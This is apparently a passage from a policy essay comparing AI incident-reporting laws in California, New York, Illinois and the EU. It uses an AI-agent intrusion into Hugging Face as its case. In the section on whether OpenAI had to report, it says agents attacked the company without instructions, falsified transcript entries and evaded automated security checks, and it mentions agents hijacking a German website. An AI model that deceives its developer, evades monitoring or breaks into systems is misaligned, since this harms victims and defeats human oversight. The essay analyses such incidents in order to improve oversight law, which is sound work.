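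Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains. Under Article 73, a separate rule, incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are reported to national authorities.

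The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories should describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and their response, analyze the cause, and keep the relevant records for at least five years. A regulator would learn much more from such a report than from California's form.

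Article 78 requires the authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

Neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish the report of a serious incident. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but signatories may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. As in California, the public is more likely to see a redacted account of a company's plans than any account of a particular incident.

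| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
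| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, reasons, short statement, whether use was internal | Same as California | Same as California | Under the Code: events, harm, cause and response |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Article 78 |
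| What reaches the public | Yearly anonymised report from 2027 | Yearly anonymised report from 2028 | Yearly anonymised report from 2029 | No compulsory report on incidents |

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the attack was a critical safety incident under that law. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, of a kind the attack didn't cause. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer, and it has three conditions.

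The deception condition requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they did. In August, investigators from METR and Redwood reported that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, though the cases they found were small experiments. According to The Next Web, the investigators also found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. These findings make the condition easier to meet than it seemed in July.

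The deception must have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. ExploitGym tested hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition.

**Catastrophic risk.** The incident must show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, even if it caused no harm. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody, cost little and fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. But the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Hundreds of agents broke into a company without instructions, which is some evidence that a far more damaging attack has become more likely.

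A lawyer could reasonably argue either side. This is a weakness in the law, because a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it must file a four-item report. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reporting is supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it first.

California took the narrower view and said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also didn't cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

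The public probably lost little from this in OpenAI's case. OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, so the 15 days would have ended on 4 August, and by then it had voluntarily published more than the form requires. The gap matters more when a company prefers to say nothing. Arnold and Llerena observe that a voluntary system exposes companies that share information to more scrutiny than those that don't.

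### Why an internal research model can escape the rules

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. SB 53 defines a frontier model by how much computing was used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it, so a large internal model can cause a reportable incident. But a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model unless it makes that model available to others.

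The summaries of risk from internal use are meant to fill this gap. Developers must send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. However, a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements for these assessments, a company has an incentive to skip them or do them less thoroughly. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't learn from them whether OpenAI had warned the state about its research model.

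Whether a model has been released matters much more in Europe. The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin when a provider places a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and OpenAI never did this with its research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before release. This exclusion makes sense for an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but this one affected Hugging Face.

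The other agents, about 5%, ran GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the European market, it might have had to report the model's use in the attack. The AI Office would then have had to decide whether so small a share of the agents had led to serious harm. OpenAI could have filed a confidential report without the public knowing.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI described these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. If California also required developers to report such conduct, the law would cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents downloaded four private code repositories. Even then,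 a developer wouldn't have to report that hackers had stolen its model's weights if the theft harmed nobody, or that a model had deceived it if the deception didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Is a confidential report enough?

The main argument for confidential reporting is that it lets a company warn the government about an unfixed flaw or a dangerous output without alerting attackers. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, as the protection for hospitals' error analyses is meant to do for hospitals. Arnold and Llerena want much broader reporting, with clear rules to keep companies' intellectual property and confidential information private. If companies trusted those rules, they would probably resist a lower reporting threshold less.

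The three state laws require little from companies in exchange for this protection. A company can describe an incident in a few sentences that contain nothing hazardous, and the state will still withhold them. A better law would have the state publish the date, the system involved, the number of people harmed and the developer's response by default. The company could ask the state to withhold a particular fact by explaining the harm that publishing it would cause. Exploits, toxin recipes and private conversations would stay confidential without a request.

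The yearly reports are a poor substitute. An incident in January 2027 may not appear in Illinois's report until two years later. It may also be hard to anonymise, because New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers registered there. If the list is short and the report mentions one incident, readers will probably guess which developer was involved. To prevent this, the agency may make the description too vague to learn from.

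Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping. Arnold and Llerena credit academics, critics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors with asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack. A state agency with a small staff may not notice that a report omits a fact an outside specialist would look for. Arnold and Llerena also recommend that governments be able to warn vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate.

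An employee might notice a serious danger or a violation of the law. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who gives the same facts to a newspaper, so these reports usually stay confidential too.

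A government office that stores dangerous evidence could become a target for thieves. Government systems are also vulnerable to AI agents, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed. All three states require officials to restrict access to reports about internal use and protect them from intruders, but New York requires only "reasonable" precautions, while California and Illinois require "all necessary" ones.

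Companies now submit only short statements, so a thief would gain little by stealing them. The risk would grow if lawmakers required companies to submit full transcripts. Officials could avoid most of that risk by reading hazardous records at the company and keeping only their notes and a hash commitment, much as Illinois's auditors may have to read unredacted documents on the premises. Article 78's rule on deleting data would limit the damage from any copies officials took.

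### Proposals for compulsory investigation

A report written by the company isn't independent evidence, whether or not it is kept secret. SB 53's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify", meaning companies manage and disclose their own risks while the government checks their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call the law a critical first step. They add that California still has to strengthen its system for assessing models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

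SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no express power to demand transcripts or question staff. Other officials have had to use their general legal powers. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena. These demands may get investigators the evidence, but prosecutors looking for violations have different aims from engineers trying to prevent the next incident.

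Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. He has good reason to want the traces, because OpenAI's agents attacked his company. Publishing the engineers' instructions would usually be safe, and OpenAI left out its prompt, which shows why a legal duty might help. But a law requiring companies to release full traces immediately would also expose working exploits and victims' data.

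Arnold and Llerena propose giving authorities investigative powers, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident. They suggest that outside auditors could do much of the fact-finding. Their questions include how secure the test environment was, how quickly the company noticed the attack, whether it had missed earlier warnings, and what safeguards it would need before restarting the models. OpenAI answered some of these in its own report, but under its agreement with METR and Redwood, the investigators could not assess its safeguards or repairs. An investigator with legal powers could assess them without the company's agreement.

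Such an investigator would need at least the following:

- the right to start an investigation when the facts are still uncertain, including after a near miss
- access to transcripts, staff and, under supervision, the model itself
- the power to order the company to preserve evidence
- control over the questions and the wording of the findings
- a duty to publish the findings, with a reason for each redaction

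The company should be able to point out hazardous passages and trade secrets before publication, but the investigator should make the final decision. Air-crash investigators work in a similar way.

Companies could object that employees would speak less freely to an official investigator than to outsiders their employer invited, especially if their words might be used in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by barring the investigator's report from damages claims, as US law does with air-crash investigators' reports, while leaving the original logs available to the courts. Finding staff would be harder, because many people who understand these models work for the companies that make them or hope to. Arnold and Llerena also warn that states often lack the resources and expertise for matters of national security. The investigator could hire outside specialists for a particular case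 and publish their financial interests.

New York may be able to improve on the current rules without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider requiring companies to report or publish more, including after a critical safety incident. The office could try to require a public account of each incident within a few months, with the dangerous details removed. But it is unclear whether the office could extend that requirement to an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which may not count as a critical safety incident.
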